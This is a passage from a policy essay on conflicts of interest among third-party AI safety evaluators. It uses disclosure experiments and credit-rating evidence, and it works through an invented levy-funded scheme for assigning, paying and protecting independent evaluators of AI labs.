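Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4. The guessers became more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but this offset only two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. They therefore did worse than guessers who had received no warning.

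Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or because they feel the warning entitles them to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found support for both explanations. It also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

Later experiments had more encouraging results when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the recipient's interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn the incentive down, and so gave better advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure also reduced bias where professional norms put the client first,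 as in medicine, but not where advisers saw themselves as in business.

AI evaluators differ from the advisers in the coin experiment, mainly because they publish under their own names and may be caught exaggerating. The experiments still give a reason to require early disclosure. An evaluator who must disclose a conflict before the work starts can drop the donor, sell the shares or leave the team, rather than just report the conflict after finishing the analysis.

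### How investors respond

Stock markets provide evidence on how readers treat conflicted advice. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) compared large and small trades after analysts' recommendations. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as if each recommendation were one step too generous. They discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had helped the company sell its shares. Small traders took recommendations literally, buying after a "buy" or a "strong buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

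Small investors may be acting reasonably, because finding out which bank sold a company's shares takes time and someone investing a few thousand dollars has little to gain from the search. A customer choosing between two AI models is in much the same position.

Bond investors also discount conflicted ratings when they have another rating to compare them with. Badoer and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with those of the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones. When S&P rated a company more favourably, investors demanded a higher interest rate than the S&P grade alone would imply. Those companies did default more often than others with the same S&P grade. When Egan-Jones gave the higher rating, it did not predict a significant difference in defaults.

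Two further results suggest that the disagreements partly reflected S&P's conflict of interest. S&P was more likely to be the more generous agency when an issuer brought it more revenue. It also became more generous to companies that lost stock analysts through brokerage mergers or closures, which left fewer outsiders to expose an inflated rating. These findings are compatible with Qin and Zhou's result that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones overall, because S&P could still have inflated some of its clients' ratings.

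Investors' scepticism did not fully solve the problem. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time, and one evaluator reports this honestly while another reports 6%. A reader who knows that half of all evaluators subtract 4 points, but not which half, will add 2 points to both reports. The honestly reported model then looks too dangerous, at 12%, and the other still looks too safe, at 8%. Badoer and colleagues found that some companies with favourable ratings avoided such a discount by borrowing from well-informed lenders instead of selling bonds to the public. A lab could similarly let its largest customers run private tests, while everyone else would still have to rely on reports they distrust.

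### Which readers can correct for a conflict

Insurers, regulators and large customers have the best chance of correcting for a disclosed conflict, because they read many reports and have the resources to compare them. They need to know which way the conflict would bias a report and how strongly it has affected the evaluator's past results. If they are told only that a lab paid for the report, they can partly infer the direction of the bias but not the size of its past effect.

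The best way to estimate how much a conflict of interest biases an evaluator's results is to have an evaluator without that conflict test the same systems. Suppose both have tested ten models, and the conflicted evaluator's failure rates average 3 percentage points lower. An insurer could add 3 points to the failure rate in that evaluator's next report. But if the individual differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, ten comparisons only narrow the average bias to between about 1 and 5 points. A register should therefore link reports on the same model and record the exact version each evaluator tested, to help readers collect comparisons quickly.

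Ordinary users and most journalists won't work out how much to discount a conflicted evaluator's result, and a list of funders doesn't help them much. Removing a serious conflict serves them better than disclosing it. When that is impossible, a second evaluator's result should appear in the same table as the conflicted one. A link would probably attract as few readers as the independent research on Credit Suisse's website did.

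## A worked arrangement with a budget

Two evaluators' results can appear side by side only if someone chooses and pays both evaluators. The design below does this for five imaginary labs, A to E, with a fund of $60 million a year. Every figure about the labs, the fund and its evaluators is invented. Real figures appear only as comparisons, with a named source.

The design needs a law that requires each lab to pay its share and admit whichever evaluators a lottery assigns to it. The law must also let a regulator stop a lab from releasing models while the lab owes money or withholds evidence.

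### What each lab pays

The law fixes the budget for five years at a time and divides it by a formula, much as the levy for the American audit regulator does:

lab's charge = $2 million + $50 million × lab's AI spending ÷ all five labs' AI spending

Spending is the average over the previous two years, so one unusual year has less effect on the bill.

| Lab (invented figures) | AI spending | Yearly charge | Charge as a share of spending |
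|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $22 million | 0.055% |
| B | $28 billion | $16 million | 0.057% |
| C | $18 billion | $11 million | 0.061% |
| D | $10 billion | $7 million | 0.070% |
| E | $4 billion | $4 million | 0.100% |

Lab A accounts for 40% of all spending, so it pays 2 + 50 × 0.40 = $22 million. Lab E accounts for 4% and pays 2 + 50 × 0.04 = $4 million. The flat $2 million is included because some costs of an evaluation, such as a secure room, are much the same at any lab, but it means Lab E pays nearly twice as much as Lab A relative to its spending. Legislators who wanted to protect new labs could drop the flat fee and divide the whole $60 million in proportion to spending, which would cut Lab E's charge to $2.4 million and raise Lab A's to $24 million.

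If Lab A's average spending fell by half, its charge would drop to $14.5 million and Lab E's would rise to $4.5 million. The fund would still receive $60 million.

### Who chooses the evaluators

A board of five people selects the evaluators, as the Independent Consultants did under the 2003 settlement. The national audit office, the academy of sciences, the insurers' association, a consumer group and the judiciary each appoint one member for a single six-year term. Members can have no financial tie to any lab for three years before or after their term. A lab can object to an appointment only on listed grounds, such as a security risk, and a judge rules on the objection. Only a court can remove a member, and only for misconduct.

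The board then approves two pools of evaluators, each with five organisations. One pool covers misuse of models by criminals, including hacking and biological weapons. The other covers loss of control, including monitoring systems and deception by models. Candidates must show past work in the subject and pass a security review, and they can't hold shares in a lab or sell it other services. Their large donors must declare any stakes in labs.

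Each lab gets one evaluator from each pool for three years. An organisation can serve at most two labs at once, with separate teams, and cannot serve the same lab twice in a row. When a term ends, the four eligible organisations in that pool can take eight assignments between them and hold at most four, so at least two can enter the draw for the next term. The board settles the lab's security objections before the draw and weights it by quality scores. Terms start in three batches, so only three or four of the ten terms end in any year.

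Ten qualified organisations would be hard to find today. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and several would be too small or have the wrong expertise. The board should start with fewer teams and save the money rather than approve weak candidates.

### Fees and backchecks

| Yearly use of the fund (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten evaluation teams | $32 million |
| Fourteen backchecks | $7 million |
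| Computing and security for evaluators | $8 million |
| Selection board, referee, public register and website | $4 million |
| Pay for evaluators waiting to join a lab | $1 million |
| Reserve | $8 million |
| Total | $60 million |

Before each draw, the board sets the fee at $500,000 a year per team member, which covers salary, office costs and insurance. The teams at Labs A and B have eight people each, those at C and D have six, and those at E have four. Lab A's two teams therefore cost 16 × $500,000 = $8 million, and the other $14 million it pays goes to shared costs. Lab E's two teams cost $4 million, which is all it pays, so the larger labs cover its backchecks and the other shared costs. A small lab can build a dangerous model too, and an accident there could bring new restrictions on all five labs, so Lab A has a reason to help pay for checks on a competitor even if it resents doing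 so.

These teams are large by current standards. METR used about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lab A's two teams would supply 16 person-years annually. The ten teams would need 64 people from a field of a few hundred, which is another reason to start small.

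The computing money would let the fund buy tokens that labs would otherwise donate. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for that assessment, and METR used most of them to analyse data. Part of the same $8 million goes to security, which labs will rightly ask about. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

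Each team publishes two major reports a year, 20 in all. After the teams submit their reports, the board randomly selects 14 for a backcheck like those in Gujarat. The chance that neither of a team's reports is checked is 6/20 × 5/19, or about 8%. University groups and government institutes outside the pools do the backchecks, because pool members who checked one another could trade favours. Each backcheck has a budget of $500,000, enough for a full person-year. A narrow question can require much less. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

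### Access, publication and later jobs

The contract gives evaluators the same access as the lab's senior risk staff, except to customer data and legally privileged documents. Before work begins, a public register lists the models, training stages and internal systems in scope. Evaluators log and date every request. If the lab refuses a request or doesn't answer within ten working days, a security-cleared referee employed by the board rules on it.

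An evaluator sends its draft to the lab and the board on the same day. The lab has 14 days to ask for redactions in four categories: security, privacy, dangerous technical detail and trade secrets. The referee reads the passages and decides on the requests within another week. The fund publishes the report on its own website 30 days after the draft is sent, with a count of the redactions and the evaluator's view of each.

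No team member may work for the lab until a year after leaving the assessment. Anyone who discusses a job there leaves the assessment at once. The fund pays their salary while they wait, and a colleague rereads their judgements from the previous year.

### The cost of candour under two contracts

One evaluator runs one of the eight-person teams at Lab A for $4 million a year. Suppose first that Lab A hired it directly and could decline to renew its contract each year. The evaluator hopes for three more years, worth $12 million, and thinks a frank report would raise its chance of losing them from 10% to 40%. A frank report would therefore cost it 0.30 × $12 million = $3.6 million in expected fees.

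Under the fund, the evaluator receives its fees until the term ends. It cannot serve Lab A in the next term whatever it writes, and its chances of work elsewhere depend on backchecks and outside reviewers. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so the cost in fees is zero.

Suppose donors also give this evaluator $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years, because it works inside frontier labs. If a lab could end the contract, those donations would face the same 30-point risk. Under the fund, Lab A can't expel the evaluator, but its staff can answer slowly and volunteer nothing. The evaluator thinks a frank report would raise the chance of losing the donations through such poor cooperation from 5% to 15%.

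The lead evaluator might also want a job at Lab A that would pay $750,000 more a year for four years. A frank report would lower the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, and the one-year wait would remove a quarter of the extra pay.

| Expected loss from a frank report (invented figures) | Lab can decline to renew | Fund assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's fees | 0.30 × $12 million = $3.6 million | 0 × $12 million = $0 |
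| Donations that depend on access | 0.30 × $6 million = $1.8 million | 0.10 × $6 million = $0.6 million |
| Lead evaluator's possible job | 0.20 × $3 million = $0.6 million | 0.20 × $2.25 million = $0.45 million |

The organisation's expected loss falls from $5.4 million to $0.6 million. The expected loss for the lead evaluator, who writes the conclusions, falls by only a quarter, so the job is now the more serious temptation for them. The remaining loss of access is also realistic. Bot Mutiny notes that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

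The zero in the table also depends on the board resisting Lab A's influence. If Lab A could persuade members to lower a critical evaluator's score, and the lower score reduced the evaluator's chance of another $12 million assignment by just five percentage points, the evaluator would again lose an expected $0.6 million in fees for being frank. The board should therefore publish each score with the reviewers' reasons.

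### A damaging report

Suppose the evaluator concludes that Lab A's main safety argument is unsound. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May 2026, when it found that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how people used the model, and METR considered the sample size, wording and framing too weak for the survey to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it wider access five months later, but it did so by choice.

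Under the fund, Lab A can publish a rebuttal beside the report, but the 30-day publication rule prevents it from delaying the report and the fixed term prevents it from changing the team. The referee matters most if the lab tries to remove the evidence instead of the conclusion. In its November assessment, METR found it hard even to describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A referee who had read those passages could judge whether each redaction was necessary.

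If these terms failed, an outsider would see a draft date on the register and no report 30 days later. Other warning signs would be a team that left before its term ended or a referee who approved nearly every redaction that labs requested.

### A refusal of access

In December 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of their pilot. Apollo had announced in November that it would examine training, evaluations and the use of models inside OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting this as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety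 Pilot* (2026).

Under the fund, both sides would argue from the fixed text of the register entry, and the referee would rule within days. Once work had begun, only the board could drop a question, and it would have to publish its reason. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic itself dropped one midway through METR's assessment, cancelling a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question, so the cancellation doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

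If Lab A ignored the referee, the regulator would treat the missing evidence as a failed evaluation and block the next release. Charging Lab A for the evaluators' wasted time would not deter it, because an idle team of eight costs about $77,000 a week, roughly what Lab A spends on AI every minute.

The clearest warning sign would be a published report that covered fewer models or training stages than its register entry. Requests still open after ten working days would show the same problem earlier. If the regulator allowed a release anyway, outsiders could compare the release date with the log.

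### The lab hires the lead evaluator

Bot Mutiny reports that the METR evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic turned down the offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. This was a reasonable response, but it relied on METR's judgement and the evaluator's decision.

Suppose Lab A approaches its lead evaluator about a job in the second year of a term. The recusal rule takes effect on the day of the first conversation, and a deputy takes over. Each team has a deputy from the start, so the work continues. If the lead accepts, the fund pays $250,000 for the year of waiting, and the budget's $1 million covers four such cases. The colleague's review goes on the register, and the board moves the lead's latest report to the front of the queue for a backcheck.

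The rule depends on people disclosing their job talks. A lead who kept quiet, finished a lenient report and resigned a month later would have broken it without leaving a record. Outsiders might notice that the name on the report had changed without explanation, or that the former lead had taken a job at Lab A less than a year after signing a report. The review of past judgements is useful here because it doesn't require proof of when the talks began.

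### A cut to the fund

Suppose the labs lobby successfully and, after three years, the legislature cuts the levy from $60 million to $40 million a year. By then the fund has $24 million in reserve. It stops adding to the reserve, so it needs only $52 million a year. That leaves an annual shortfall of $12 million, which the reserve can cover for two years. Each team costs about $4.7 million a year, including its share of backchecks and computing, so the fund must cut three teams to balance its budget. Because the teams' terms are staggered, enough of them end in those two years that the fund can do this without breaking a contract.

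A complete repeal would be harder to survive. Fees and computing cost $40 million a year, so $24 million would fund every team for about seven months. Since reports appear every six months, each team could finish and publish its current one.

Donors could fill part of the gap. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, more than this fund would collect in a year. But some donors might own shares in the labs, so the board would have to apply its rules on donors' stakes to its own income.

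A cut is easiest to hide by doing fewer backchecks, because skipping them delays no report and upsets no lab. An outsider should therefore count the backchecks each year. Fewer than 14 while ten teams are still at work would be a warning sign. So would new terms shorter than three years, or a reserve that shrank in a year without a cut.

### A cheaper version for one lab

Even without a law, one lab could set up part of this for $12 million over three years. It would pay the full amount in advance to a trustee, such as a university or a law firm with no other business from the lab, and could not take it back. The trustee would draw one evaluator from three that had passed the lab's security checks.

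| Three-year cost (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| One team of five people | $7.5 million |
| A backcheck of each of the six reports | $3.0 million |
| Trustee and referee | $0.9 million |
| Pay for evaluators waiting to join the lab | $0.6 million |
| Total | $12.0 million |

At $4 million a year, this costs no more than Lab E's charge under the levy. During the term, the evaluator's fees are as safe as they would be under the fund, because the trustee already holds the money. At the end of the term, though, the lab can decline to pay for another three years. If a frank report makes the lab 30 percentage points more likely to decline, and the evaluator would have a one-in-three chance in the next draw, the evaluator's expected loss from being frank is 0.30 × 1/3 × $7.5 million = $0.75 million. If the lab hired the same team directly and chose whether to renew it, the expected loss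 would be $2.25 million.

The lab should publish the whole contract, because a general promise is too open to interpretation. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the assessments fall short of Altman's September promise. The contract should also require the lab to disclose that it paid for the report whenever it cites it. Transluce already sets this condition for all its paid evaluations.

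The cheaper version loses the second evaluator, so readers have only the backchecks to compare with the main report. It also loses the rule against shopping for evaluators, so the lab can buy a friendlier report and advertise that one. The evaluator's staff no longer have to wait a year before joining the lab, because a private ban might not hold up in California. Instead, they are offered pay to wait, which they can turn down. Signing is also voluntary, so labs that don't want an evaluator won't sign.

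Access suffers most without a regulator, because nobody can block a model's release when the lab withholds evidence. The trustee could publish the refusal and sue for breach of contract, but the court would probably rule long after the release.
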